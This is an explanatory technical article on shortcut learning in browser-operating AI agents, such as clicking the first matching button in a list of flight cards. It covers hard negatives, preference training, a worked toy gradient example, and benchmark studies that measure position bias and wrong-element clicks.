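# Shortcut learning in web-interface agents: why models click the first matching button and how hard negatives are used against it

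## How a web agent chooses what to click

A web agent is a program that operates a browser on a person's behalf. It gives a language model an instruction and a description of the current page, carries out the action the model returns, such as a click, and repeats the process on the changed page. Each time, the model has to choose one element from the dozens or hundreds on the page. Shortcut learning is one way this choice goes wrong. The model learns a rule that works on its training pages, such as clicking the first button with the right label, but fails elsewhere.

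Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Imitation to Discrimination*, illustrate the problem with a flight search. The user's instruction is "Select the United Airlines flight departing at 10:00 AM". The results page is a list of flight cards with the same nesting, the same class names and the same "Select" button. In simplified form, with made-up departure times, two neighbouring cards look like this:

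```html
<div class="flight-card">
  <div class="airline">United</div>
  <div class="time">10:00 AM</div>
  <button class="btn-select">Select</button>
</div>
<div class="flight-card">
  <div class="airline">Delta</div>
  <div class="time">10:00 AM</div>
  <button class="btn-select">Select</button>
</div>
```

The two button lines are identical, and the airline's name sits in a separate element next to the button. A browser turns HTML into a tree of nested elements, the Document Object Model (DOM), where the name and the button are siblings under one card. Both flights leave at ten, so they can be told apart only by airline. A model that looks only at the buttons can't tell which one to click. It has to find the word "United" and then the button that shares a card with it.

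In this example, the United card happens to come first. A model that always clicks the first "Select" button would choose correctly here but pick the wrong airline if the site listed Delta first.

### The basic terms

Grounding means finding the page element that an instruction refers to, called the target. Here, the target is the button in the United card. Its defining attribute, the fact that makes it the target, is the airline's name.

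The Delta button is a distractor, a wrong element that a model might plausibly click. A link to the privacy policy would also be wrong, but hardly any model would click it, so training on it would help little. A hard negative is a distractor that developers use in training as a wrong answer because it closely resembles the target. Peng and colleagues find hard negatives by comparing page code, while *ConClick* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects elements that existing models clicked by mistake.

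A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the training pages without using the defining attribute. One example, in the wording of Peng and colleagues, is "Click the first Select button". Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on the instruction. If the instruction is "select the first flight on the list", position is the defining attribute, so clicking the first button is correct. Models also make mistakes with position and order. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) lists misreading ordinal positions and confusing newest with oldest among the recurring errors of screen-operating agents.

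*GoClick* (Li, Chen and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes instructions that describe an element by its place ("the button at the top right"), its appearance, its function, or a combination of these. Appearance and function don't help on the flight page, because all the buttons look alike and do the same kind of thing. The paper's closest example is "the red close button in the settings menu", where the menu helps identify the button, as the card does on the flight page.

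### Page code in, element number out

Raw HTML is long, and most of it is irrelevant to the choice, so developers clean it first. Peng and colleagues delete scripts, style sheets, vector graphics and the page's header data. They keep seven attributes, including the class name and screen-reader label, and cut long texts to their first 50 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Then they number every element that a user can operate. The model answers with an element's number and an operation. In their sample input, the search button is number 43, and the correct answer is to click element 43.

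On the flight page, the two buttons might get the numbers 17 and 24. Because the numbers rise from the top of the code to the bottom, they distinguish the buttons by position but don't indicate which airline each button belongs to.

Many agents instead work from the accessibility tree, an outline of roles and labels that browsers build for screen readers. In an example from *Snapshots*, a documentation page for the browser-automation library Playwright, every element has a reference such as e10, and the model clicks an element by returning its reference. The example is a to-do list with two checkboxes, e10 and e14, both named "Toggle Todo". The model can distinguish them only by the text next to them, "Buy groceries" and "Water flowers". Names repeat even on very plain pages. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows a wiki's home page as HTML, as an accessibility tree and as a screenshot, and the page has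 two links named "HomePage", numbered 7 and 10.

Cleaning can also remove the card itself. BrowserGym, a toolkit for running web agents, drops wrapper elements that have no properties of their own. As *Region4Web* (2026) points out, grouped content then collapses into a flat list. A flight page built from plain wrappers would come out roughly like this:

```
StaticText 'United'
StaticText '10:00 AM'
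[17] button 'Select'
StaticText 'Delta'
StaticText '10:00 AM'
[24] button 'Select'
```

Both airline names are still there, but nothing shows which button belongs to which airline. Button 17 is two lines below "United" and directly above "Delta", so the model has to infer that a name belongs to the button after it. The method in *Region4Web* would keep the wrapper around each flight card, because it keeps any wrapper with at least two branches that have visible content.

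In *Read More, Think More* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with HTML than with the accessibility tree, while weaker open models often did worse. The HTML included layout information as well as extra nesting, so the nesting may not explain all of the improvement.

### Screenshot in, coordinates out

Other agents receive a screenshot of the page and output a point to click. Zhang and colleagues define grounding in this setting as predicting a click location from an instruction and a screenshot. Li and colleagues also accept a box around the element as an answer.

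Models give click coordinates in different units. The screenshot prompt in *Beyond Pixels* (2025) tells the model to count pixels from the top left corner. OpenAI's computer tool also returns pixel coordinates, such as (405, 157). Gemini models answer on a grid from 0 to 999 in each direction, according to Google's *Computer use* documentation, and the developer's program scales the answer to the window. On a screen of 1,440 by 900 pixels, the answer (450, 120) becomes a click at pixel (648, 108). If the flight cards form a column, the right and wrong answers may have the same x value and differ only in y.

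*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) sorts current products by what they read. OpenAI's Operator, Skyvern and the computer-use agents built on Claude and Gemini work mainly from screenshots, Browser Use from the DOM, and AutoGen's WebSurfer from the accessibility tree. Page code may include buttons below the visible part of the page, which a screenshot agent can find only by scrolling.

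One prompt in *Beyond Pixels* combines a screenshot with a text list. Each operable element in the screenshot has a numbered box, the list uses the same numbers, and the model picks from the list. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends that the model write a short program to drive the browser instead of returning single clicks.

### What "first" means

In page code, the "first" element is the one whose opening tag appears earliest in the HTML. *The Impact of Element Ordering on LM Agent Performance* (Chi, Talwalkar and Donahue, 2024) describes this order, a pre-order traversal of the DOM, as the default way of listing a page's elements. The program lists an element, then everything inside it from beginning to end, then the next sibling.

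In a screenshot, the "first" button is the one nearest the top or, within a row, usually the one nearest the left. This order can differ from the order in the page code. Style rules can move a card from the end of the code to the top of the screen, and *A11y-Compressor* (2026) criticises common ways of shortening the accessibility tree for overlooking such mismatches. Scrolling down one screen also puts a different "Select" button first in the screenshot, while the first one in the full page code stays the same.

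Chi and colleagues measured how much the order in which a page's elements are listed affects a model's performance. They used easy tasks that an earlier agent had completed on VisualWebArena, a set of practice websites. The models received a screenshot with numbered boxes and a text list of the elements. With the list in its normal order, GPT-4V completed 74% of the tasks and Gemini 1.5 Pro completed 64%. With the list in random order, they completed 44% and 37%. Deleting the elements' text lowered Gemini's score to 35%, about the same as randomizing the order.

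Newer models have long since replaced both. The drop does not show that either model was clicking the first matching button, because shuffling also separates "United" from its button, which would hurt even a model that reads the cards properly.

When the model writes browser code, the shortcut and the correct rule become two different commands. Playwright's *Locators*, another page of the library's documentation, has a case much like the flight search, with two product cards and two identical "Add to cart" buttons. Carried over to the flights, the commands are:

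```python
# the shortcut
page.get_by_role("button", name="Select").first.click()

# the rule that uses the defining attribute
page.locator(".flight-card").filter(has_text="United") \
    .get_by_role("button", name="Select").click()
```

The first command clicks the first "Select" button in the DOM. The second finds the card that contains "United" and clicks the button inside it. If the page had two United flights, the second command would stop with an error, because Playwright won't click when several elements match, and the script would also need to specify the departure time. Adding `.first` turns that protection off. Playwright's developers advise against it because the command may click the wrong element if the page changes. A model that answers with an element number or a point has no such protection, because it always gives a single place to click.

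### Two ways to train the choice

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model further to reproduce recorded correct actions. The model receives the flight page, the instruction and the recorded answer, element 17, and training makes that answer more probable. The recording does not mark the Delta button as the mistake to avoid. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* notes more generally that supervised fine-tuning does not explicitly suppress recurring errors.

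Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same instruction on the same page, one right (element 17) and one wrong (element 24). It raises the probability of the right answer relative to the wrong one. Peng and colleagues add this step after supervised fine-tuning and take the wrong answers from the model's own errors.

### What a wrong click costs

Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent told to review an invoice's details. Clicking "Pay now" instead of "Review details" may start a payment, while clicking the empty background may change nothing and let the agent try again. Under the usual score, the share of clicks that land inside the target, both errors count equally as misses. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report the element error rate, the share of all predictions that land on a wrong element.

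Averaged over ten screenshot models, roughly 74% to 88% of misses, depending on the dataset, hit a wrong element rather than the background. Many of those clicks would have been harmless, since opening the wrong menu wastes only a second or two, but others can do damage. With numbered page code of the sort that Peng and colleagues use, a model can't hit the background, because only operable elements have numbers. Any wrong number that exists on the page therefore operates something.

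The damage can also grow over later steps. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that an early mistake shapes every step after it, and that a submitted form or completed payment may stay in force whatever the agent does next, whereas someone can still correct a chatbot's misstatement. At first, the agent can easily undo the wrong "Select" click on the flight page with the browser's back button. But the click looks like progress, because the next page has a field for the passenger's name, just as United's would. The agent can then fill in every later field correctly and still buy a Delta ticket.

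OpenAI and Google both tell developers to keep the user in control of purchases and other consequential actions. Google's sample instructions have the model complete the preparatory steps and then ask the user before a final click such as "Confirm Purchase". The agent made its mistake several pages earlier, on a button that needed no confirmation, so this check helps only if the traveller notices the airline's name before approving the purchase.

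## Why a model learns to click the first match

The wrong "Select" click comes from training. Supervised fine-tuning rewards a model for making the recorded answer more probable, however the model arrives at it. If the recorded answer is button 17, training rewards a model that picks it by looking for the word "United" just as much as one that picks it because it is the first button with the right label. Any feature of the input that helps predict the recorded clicks can therefore come to influence the model's choices. These features include the airline's name and the button's place in the list, colour and position on the screen. The button's place in the list is much easier to use than the airline's name, which the model has to connect to the button through the card they share.

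### A worked example with two weights

The following example is only an illustration. Its numbers are invented, and it is far simpler than any real model. Suppose a model gives every "Select" button a score based on two features:

```
score = w_a × match + w_p × earliness
```

Match is 1 if the card around the button fits the instruction and 0 if it doesn't. Earliness falls in even steps from 1 for the first card in the list to 0 for the last. The model clicks the button with the highest score. Training adjusts the two weights, w_a and w_p, which both start at zero.

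Each training example pairs the target with one distractor from the same page. The target matches the instruction and the distractor doesn't, so the difference between their scores, the margin, is:

```
margin = w_a + w_p × lead
lead   = earliness of target − earliness of distractor
```

The lead is positive when the target comes before the distractor. The pairwise logistic loss is large when the distractor outscores the target and small when the target is well ahead:

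```
loss = log(1 + e^(−margin))
```

Its gradient with respect to w_p is:

```
d(loss)/d(w_p) = −lead / (1 + e^margin)
```

Training moves each weight against its gradient, so each pair changes w_p by an amount proportional to lead / (1 + e^margin). The denominator is always positive, so the sign of the lead determines whether w_p rises or falls. If the target comes before its distractor, w_p rises, which favours clicking the first match, and if the target comes after, w_p falls. The change gets smaller as the model gives the right answer a higher probability. The change in w_a has the same form with 1 in place of the lead, so w_a always rises.

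In a hypothetical dataset of five-card lists, the first card is the target in 60% of the examples and each of the other four is the target in 10%. The distractor is equally likely to be any of the four non-target cards.

| Target's place | Earliness | Share of examples | Average lead over a distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 60% | +0.625 |
| 2nd | 0.75 | 10% | +0.3125 |
| 3rd | 0.5 | 10% | 0 |
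| 4th | 0.25 | 10% | −0.3125 |
| 5th | 0 | 10% | −0.625 |

The average lead, weighted by the shares, is 0.3125. At the start of training, the margin is zero and the denominator is 2, so the average push is about 0.16 on w_p and 0.5 on w_a. If each card were the target in 20% of the examples, the leads would cancel and the average push on w_p would be zero.

Ordinary supervised fine-tuning compares the target with all the candidates at once. In the same toy model, its first push on w_p is in the same direction and equals the target's average earliness minus the average for the whole list, or 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

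So far, w_p does no harm, because the weight on the match grows about three times as fast and the matching card wins even from last place. w_p becomes harmful when the model can't tell which card matches, for example because cleaning has flattened the page into a list. Suppose this makes both cards look like non-matches in some training examples. The margin in those pairs is just w_p × lead, so only position can reduce the loss. Training then raises w_p until the upward and downward pushes on it balance, at about 1.9 in the five-card example.

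The resulting model reads the cards when it can and otherwise clicks the first button. On the unreadable training pages, that click is right 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The habit also makes the model overconfident. With w_p at 1.9, it favours the first card over the last with 87% confidence without having read either. If the positions had been balanced, w_p would have settled at zero and the model would have favoured no position. Developers can move towards that balance by reordering the cards or by choosing distractors that come before the target.

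Targets may well tend to appear early on real training pages, because many of the recorded clicks come from people, who favour the top of a list. In an experiment with 48 display positions, *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found a stronger position bias in humans than in AI agents. A model trained to imitate people's clicks could learn this bias.

### Where the phrase comes from

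In a note inside their flight figure, Peng and colleagues use "click the first Select button" as their example of the shortcut that training on the United and Delta buttons should prevent. They do not measure how often any model follows it. They report the share of correct choices on Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on real websites, but not where the wrong choices were on the page.

The pair in the figure is also a doubtful remedy. The Delta card comes immediately after the United card, so the lead is positive, and in the two-weight model this pair raises both w_a and w_p. It would teach the model to read the airline's name but also reward it for clicking the first button. If the Delta card were on top, the pair would lower w_p.

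### Do agents favour the first option?

Most direct measurements come from agents that choose between products or businesses. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) tested AI shoppers with pairs of products and found that they chose the one presented first in 56.3% of 14,976 trials. The share rose to about 65% when the cues for choosing were weak. When two products had the same price and no cue set them apart, every model took the first one almost every time. The toy model behaves in much the same way, since position matters most when other cues are weak. When the shoppers worked from images, they almost always chose the first option.

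Other tests found much smaller effects. In *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026), models recommended a hotel 2.1 percentage points less often when it was second in a list of five than when it was first, and 3.7 points less often when it was fifth. Position had almost no effect on most models, but Gemini 2.0 Flash favored the first hotel by about 26 points. Most language models also showed little position bias in the experiment with 48 positions.

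A model may prefer a position other than the first. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) gave agents search results with three identical businesses, and the small model Qwen3-4B chose the third 57.1% of the time when looking for a Mexican restaurant and 66.7% of the time for a contractor. The same study found a much more general preference for the first offer. Agents accepted the first proposal they received between 60% and 100% of the time, often without waiting for another. Arriving first is different from appearing first on a page, but a browsing agent can make a similar mistake by clicking an acceptable flight before scrolling down to the right one.

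None of these choices has a target in the sense used here. If two products are equally good, taking the first is a harmless way to break the tie. It becomes a shortcut only when the instruction makes one option right and the other wrong, for example by including the word "United".

*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that situation. It gave models text lists of 5 to 160 options with exactly one right answer, on tasks ranging from question answering to medical diagnosis. As the lists grew, accuracy fell and the models' choices shifted further towards the early options. The shift remained when the numbering was reversed, which suggests that the models were responding to an option's position in the list rather than its low number. This matters for agents that read numbered page code, where earlier items normally have lower numbers.

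They also inserted the right answer at different places in an otherwise unchanged list. Before each insertion, they noted which wrong option the model rated highest. The later the right answer appeared, the more often the model still chose that wrong option.

Longer text alone does not explain the fall in accuracy. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text changed the score of one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by no more than two points on a question-answering task, though it lowered the model's score by up to 8.5 points on a medical one. These results from text lists may not carry over to web pages, because most of the models were small open ones and each option contained all the information needed to judge it, whereas the meaning of a "Select" button depends on the card around it.

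Stronger models seem less drawn to the first option. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found no excess of first-option choices among frontier models answering questions about videos. Avoidance of the last option was more persistent, appearing in 21 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, although for two frontier models the effect was only about 1.6 and 0.6 points on one benchmark. The options were always lettered in alphabetical order, so it's unclear whether the models avoided the last position or the last letter.

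### What the 2024 shuffling experiment shows

Chi and colleagues' shuffling experiment, now mainly of historical interest, also tested two orders based on where the elements appear on the screen. Raster order runs left to right and top to bottom, like English text. The other order uses t-SNE, which places two-dimensional positions along a single line while trying to keep neighbours together. The table gives the share of VisualWebArena tasks completed with each order.

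| Order of elements | GPT-4V | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page code (normal) | 74% | 64% | 28% |
| t-SNE | 61% | 44% | 24% |
| Raster | 54% | 39% | 30% |
| Random | 37% | 37% | 20% |

For GPT-4V in random order, another table in the same paper gives 44%, the figure quoted earlier.

GPT-4V and Gemini did better with t-SNE order than with raster order. If they had mainly been clicking whatever came first, raster order should have suited them better, because it starts at the top of the page, as people do, while a t-SNE ordering may start in any corner. A likely reason for the result is that t-SNE keeps related elements together, so that "United" stays near its button. Chi and colleagues chose the method for this purpose. In the agents' runs, they saw agents using neighbouring elements as clues and struggling when related elements were far apart in the list.

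This looks more like legitimate use of structure than like a shortcut, but the evidence is weak. The test had only about fifty tasks, so each counted for nearly two points, and Llama 3 did slightly better with raster order. The tasks also favoured the normal order, because the original agent had already completed all of them using that order. On OmniACT, a larger set of desktop and web tasks, random order lowered scores less. Gemini scored 57% with random order and 61% with raster order when people had marked the elements on the screen. It scored 40% with random order and 47% with t-SNE order when a detection program had found the elements.

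A test for the shortcut has to keep each airline with its button and change only the order of the cards. More recent work tests position more directly. The GUI-Perturbed benchmark, for example, shuffles buttons.

### Surface cues in screenshots

A model that works from screenshots can learn to rely on a fixed place on the screen. Nayak, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *UI-Vision*, tested models on screenshots from 83 desktop programs. In one example, they asked UI-TARS, a model trained to operate graphical interfaces, to find the button that minimises a window. The screenshot came from a Mac, which has its window controls at the top left, but the model pointed to the top right, where Windows puts them.

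If most of the training screenshots came from Windows, the rule "minimise is at the top right" would have predicted the recorded click very well. This explanation is plausible, but it concerns a single example. Nayak and colleagues report that models sometimes carry layout assumptions from one system to another, but they don't count how often. They also found a problem closer to the one on the flight page, where models often understood the request and looked in the right area but failed to pick the correct element from several that looked alike.

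Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, used saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR to measure how an item's appearance and position influence web agents. They changed only the presentation of the first item on each page, in 48 ways that included different colours, fonts, sizes and positions. Four models, instructed to find the "best" laptop, hotel or other item on the page, then browsed by scrolling and clicking, with 50 trials for each variant.

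Moving the first item to the end of the page had one of the largest effects. The table gives the share of trials in which each agent clicked the item and the share in which it mentioned the item in its written reasoning, averaged over the websites.

| Agent | Clicked when first | Clicked when last | Mentioned when first | Mentioned when last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 7B | 26% | 11% | 56% | 29% |
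| Qwen3-VL 8B | 32% | 12% | 55% | 42% |
| GLM-4.1V 9B | 28% | 3% | 41% | 33% |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 36% | 0.8% | 65% | 15% |

None of the four agents simply clicked the first item, since the highest figure is 36%. The mention rates suggest different reasons for the drop. OpenAI's agent rarely mentioned the item when it was last, so it may often have chosen before scrolling that far. GLM still mentioned the item in a third of the trials but almost never clicked it, so failing to notice it can't explain most of the change.

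Yu and colleagues report that striking colours and large cards attracted clicks. Coloured backgrounds raised the click rate by an average of 11.7 points across seven colours. GLM's click rate rose from 28% to 77% with a green background. Cards at 1.2 and 1.5 times the normal size gained 12 and 20 points over a card shrunk to 0.8 times. Fonts and text colours usually made little difference.

Across all the models and websites, the effect of moving the item to last place is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0003). The evidence is weaker for moving it to the middle (p = 0.098) and for the largest card (p = 0.08), since both p-values are above the usual threshold of 0.05.

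The agents did read the cards. Blurring only an item's picture had little effect on most of them, but blurring the whole card, including the text, cut the click rate of OpenAI's agent from 36% to between 2% and 6%. Like the shopping tests, this experiment measured preference, not grounding. "Best" does not single out one item, so an agent swayed by an orange background had not necessarily made a mistake. The study shows which cues can change an agent's choice, but not whether they would override an instruction to select United.

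In *GUI-Primitives*, Jahin and Parvez (2026) gave 19 models pairs of instructions for the same screenshot, such as "click the element to the left of Save" and "click the element to the right of Save". A model that clicks the same place both times can get at most one of the two right. Among the pairs with errors, Qwen2.5-VL clicked practically the same place for both instructions 37% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 25% and GPT-5 24%. Clicks counted as practically the same if they were no further apart than a tenth of the screenshot's shorter side, so some may have been aimed at two elements close together.

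The models also favored the left. Their clicks landed on one of the two possible answers 2.7 times as often when the correct one was on the left. Of the clicks that landed on one of the two, 97% were correct for "left of" but only 72% for "right of". These percentages exclude the 83% of clicks in the left-right tests that missed both elements. Jahin and Parvez hypothesize that the models may have absorbed the layouts most common in their training data.

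The five best models could usually identify an item by its position, choosing correctly 80% to 83% of the time when the instruction asked for, say, the first or second item in a list. But the vertical tests showed no general bias towards the top of the screen. Among clicks that landed on one of the two possible answers, 98% were correct for "below" and 82% for "above", so the errors leaned downwards. In a column of flight cards, that would favour the later button over the first one.

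## How to test whether a model relies on a shortcut

On test pages where the target comes first, accuracy doesn't show whether a model relies on the shortcut. The easiest check is to look at where the model's existing wrong clicks landed. Altering the test pages or rewording the instructions takes more work but shows what the model's choices depend on.

### Sorting wrong clicks by what they hit

Zhang and colleagues sorted the wrong clicks among 161,640 predictions made by ten screenshot models on five datasets. A program called OmniParser-v2 marked the text and icons it could detect in each screenshot. They counted a wrong click inside a marked region as hitting an element, and any other wrong click as hitting the background. The earlier figure of roughly 74% to 88% of wrong clicks hitting an element comes from this analysis.

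To see whether chance could explain the figure, they calculated how often a click at a random point outside the target would hit an element. The median ranged from 23% to 39% across datasets, so the models were aiming at elements. But the baseline is weak, because any model that has learned to click on buttons rather than empty space will beat it, whether or not it confuses the target with something similar.

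Shared mistakes are more informative. In 55% to 79% of the examples that at least two models got wrong, two or more models chose the same distractor. In 13% to 28% of the examples that at least five got wrong, five or more chose the same one. Models choosing wrong elements at random from dozens would rarely agree this often. The agreement could come from a common habit of clicking the first match, but it could also come from an icon that every model misunderstands.

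They also separated near misses from far ones. A near miss falls inside a rectangle centred on the target and three times its width and height. Wrong clicks were at least 2.7 times as dense inside this rectangle as outside it, but in all 50 combinations of model and dataset the largest group of errors was clicks on elements outside it. A far miss can still be on the next card. If a "Select" button is 100 pixels wide and 40 high, the rectangle reaches only 60 pixels above and below the button's centre, so the button in a card 150 pixels further down counts as far.

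The labels contain some noise. Two people checked 100 clicks that the program had classed as off-target and agreed with the label on 92 of them. Because detected text counts as an element, a click on the word "United" would be labeled as hitting a wrong element even if the click did nothing.

Accuracy is a poor substitute for sorting errors by where they land. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of high-resolution professional software, GUI-Libra-8B was right more often than UI-TARS-1.5 (54.8% against 49.7%) but also hit wrong elements more often (38.2% of all predictions against 33.0%). More of UI-TARS-1.5's misses fell on the background.

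None of these categories identifies a first-match error. To identify one, a developer would also need to record whether each wrongly clicked element has the same label as the target and whether it is the first element on the page with that label. If the page code is available, a short script can do this for every error in an existing test log.

### Checking that a wrong click was wrong

Some clicks outside the target still do what the user wanted. On a flight site, for example, the "Select" button and the flight number beside it may open the same booking page. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, measured how often this happens by carrying out the clicks. Their program opens a page in a browser, clicks where the model pointed and records the result, such as a new address, a dialog or a visible change. It blocks requests that would alter the site's data, so every click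 starts from the same page.

Three strong open models were tested on two working sites, a code-hosting site and an online shop. The usual scoring counted some clicks as misses even though they had the same result as clicking the target. These clicks made up about one in five misses on the code site and about one in three on the shop. Correcting for this raised each model's accuracy by about two points.

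Reviewers also judged 360 misses on ScreenSpot-v2, an older benchmark of screenshots from phones, desktop programs and websites. They accepted 6.4% as correct overall, with 14.4% on web screenshots and about 1% on the others. Zhang and colleagues reached a similar overall figure when they had Gemini 3.5 Flash review 500 wrong-element clicks. It judged that only the marked target fitted the instruction in 94% of cases, so at most 6% had a valid alternative. Most wrong-element clicks are therefore real errors, but checking for valid alternatives matters more in tests on web pages than in tests on desktop software.

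Duplicate labels make the check especially important. On the code site, 193 of the 3,586 test items had an instruction that fitted several elements, all of which did the same thing. On those items, the models hit the marked copy only 28.5% to 35.2% of the time but achieved the right result 90.7% to 100% of the time. Counting only the marked copy would have made the models seem severely confused by duplicates.

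Another 301 items are closer to the flight page, because their matching elements led to different results. The models did poorly on these under both ways of scoring. But the instructions gave only the element's type and text, as in "Click the button 'Select'", so even a model with no shortcut would be expected to score low, having no way to tell which copy the user wanted. These items could still show whether a model favors the first match. If it nearly always picks the first of several elements that fit equally well, that preference could cause errors once the instruction includes "United".

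### Comparing look-alikes with unrelated wrong answers

*AutoGUI-v2* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions instead of clicks to test whether models confuse similar elements. It groups elements that look alike and have similar text but do different things. A model sees one of them highlighted and chooses what would happen if a user clicked, dragged or otherwise operated it. "Hard" wrong options describe what a look-alike would do, and "easy" ones describe an unrelated function on the screen. The table shows, for individual elements, the share of all answers that were of each kind.

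| Model | Right | Chose a look-alike's outcome | Chose an unrelated outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.3% | 18.0% | 11.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.9% | 17.8% | 15.4% |
| GPT-5 | 66.5% | 16.9% | 16.6% |
| GLM-4.5V | 64.8% | 20.6% | 14.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 61.3% | 23.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 57.1% | 27.2% | 15.7% |

Every model chose look-alike outcomes more often than unrelated ones, though GPT-5's gap was only 0.3 points. The models differed mostly in their look-alike errors. Qwen3-VL 8B's rate of look-alike errors was about nine points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but its rate of unrelated errors was only four points higher. On questions about larger regions of the screen, GPT-5 did much better overall but had a wider gap, with 9.1% look-alike errors and 2.8% unrelated ones.

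The gap between these figures depends on how many options of each kind a question offers. A model guessing at random between two look-alikes and one unrelated option would choose a look-alike twice as often. Knowing what a button does is also a different skill from finding it.

A separate part of the benchmark tests whether models can point to an element among look-alikes from a description of its function. The best model, Qwen3-VL 32B, was right 71.1% of the time, compared with 95.7% on ScreenSpot-v2. Look-alikes probably explain only part of that drop, since the same model scored 80.7% on the same kind of elements when the description gave their appearance.

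GPT-5 scored 3.8% on this task, but the score may reflect how it was measured more than the model's ability. Jahin and Parvez found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shrink large screenshots before the model sees them, so the coordinates it returns refer to the smaller image. In their first run of GPT-5 on ScreenSpot-Pro, about 1,500 of 1,581 records needed rescaling. Without rescaling, the clicks shift towards the top left of the original screenshot, which can look like a shortcut. A tester should rule out this error before interpreting where the clicks land.

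### Altering the page or the wording

A page that never changes can't show whether a model has learned where a button usually is or how to find it. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, therefore changed the page and the instruction separately. They took 390 steps from saved Mind2Web pages and rendered each page in four versions:

- the original
- a version with a new visual style and shuffled buttons
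- a version at 70% zoom
- a version with smaller text

Each version had a direct instruction, such as "Click on 'Submit' button", and a relational one, such as "Click on the button above 'Email'". Three models were tested with and without written reasoning before the click.

Every altered page has an unaltered version, which allows an item-by-item comparison of results. The flip rate is the share of items whose result changes between right and wrong, in either direction. The net loss is the fall in accuracy. If 40 of 390 results change, the flip rate is 10.3% regardless of direction. The net loss is zero if 20 get worse and 20 get better, but 5.1 points if 30 get worse and 10 get better.

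McNemar's test checks whether such an imbalance is larger than chance would produce. It ignores the items whose result stayed the same. If b results went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the statistic with the usual correction for small counts is:

```
statistic = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)
```

Values above about 3.84 are significant at the 5% level. The even split gives (0 − 1)² / 40, or 0.025, and the uneven split gives (20 − 1)² / 40, or about 9. When fewer than 25 results changed, Wang and colleagues used an exact calculation instead.

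The next table shows the share of correct clicks with both kinds of instruction, averaged over the runs with and without reasoning.

| Model | Direct | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 86.9% | 83.6% | 45.0% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 7B | 91.0% | 84.9% | 35.0% | 29.6% |
| GTA1 7B | 92.8% | 89.2% | 65.8% | 57.8% |

Relational wording lowered scores by 27 to 56 points, far more than any change to the page did. Zooming out to 70% lowered them by 3 to 8 points, a significant loss in nine of twelve tests. Some models clicked whatever was now where the target had been at normal size. This is direct evidence of a position shortcut, although Wang and colleagues describe it from examples and don't count how often it happened. Further training on altered pages did not remove the weakness.

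The relational results are harder to interpret. With a direct instruction, a model can search for the word "Submit" and click it. A relational instruction names only a neighbouring element, so label matching leads to the wrong one. A large drop in performance on relational instructions could mean that the model depends on label matching, or that it is poor at spatial relations, which is a missing skill and not necessarily a shortcut.

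One failure that Wang and colleagues call "text matching bias" may not be a failure. A model asked to click the "First Name" text box clicked the words "First Name" above it, but on many web forms, clicking a label puts the cursor in its box. Labels of this kind were the second-largest group of harmless alternatives that Yuan and colleagues found on the code-hosting site.

#### Three related models

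All three models in the table have the same architecture. UI-TARS-1.5 is Qwen2.5-VL trained further on interface data, including with supervised fine-tuning and preference training. GTA1 is UI-TARS-1.5 trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded clicks inside the target.

UI-TARS-1.5 scored four points higher than Qwen2.5-VL on direct instructions but ten points lower on relational ones. We would expect this if the extra training strengthened label matching and weakened reading of the layout. GTA1 then reached 65.8% on relational instructions, which suggests that the reward for correct clicks helped. But each step changed both the training data and the method, and ByteDance hasn't published the full training details for UI-TARS-1.5. With only one model at each stage, we can't tell from this comparison which change mattered.

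Written reasoning narrowed UI-TARS-1.5's gap between direct and relational instructions from 63.3 to 48.7 points, so part of the gap came from the model failing to use what it could already see. But GTA1 did worse with reasoning on both kinds of instruction.

Common ancestry also weakens the evidence from shared distractors. The ten models that Zhang and colleagues compared include two related ones, UI-TARS-1.5 and GTA1, so some of the agreement between models may be inherited.

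#### Why shuffled buttons didn't reveal the shortcut

Shuffling the buttons, which seems to test for the first-match rule, changed 698 of 4,680 results. This flip rate of 14.9% is nearly as high as the 15.5% for zoom. But 378 results got worse and 320 got better, so accuracy fell by only about 1.2 points. Only one of the twelve tests was significant, which is little more than chance would produce.

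The small loss does not show that the models were free of the shortcut. Wang and colleagues rejected any test page on which another element matched the target's description, so every remaining target was the only match. Clicking the first match is always right on such a page, wherever the button moves. A model that followed this rule perfectly would lose nothing from the shuffling and would fail only on the rejected pages.

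The flips are also hard to attribute, because this version changed colours, borders and fonts along with the order, and any of these may have caused them. A test of order also needs a second run on the unaltered page to measure how many results change between identical runs.

#### Taking away the screenshot

A cruder alteration keeps the instruction but replaces the screenshot with a blank image. When Jahin and Parvez did this with Qwen2.5-VL on their own benchmark, its accuracy fell from 22.0% to 6.5%. The remaining 6.5% can only come from guesses about where things usually are. When they instead used a screenshot from a different item that tested the same spatial relation, accuracy was still 14.8%.

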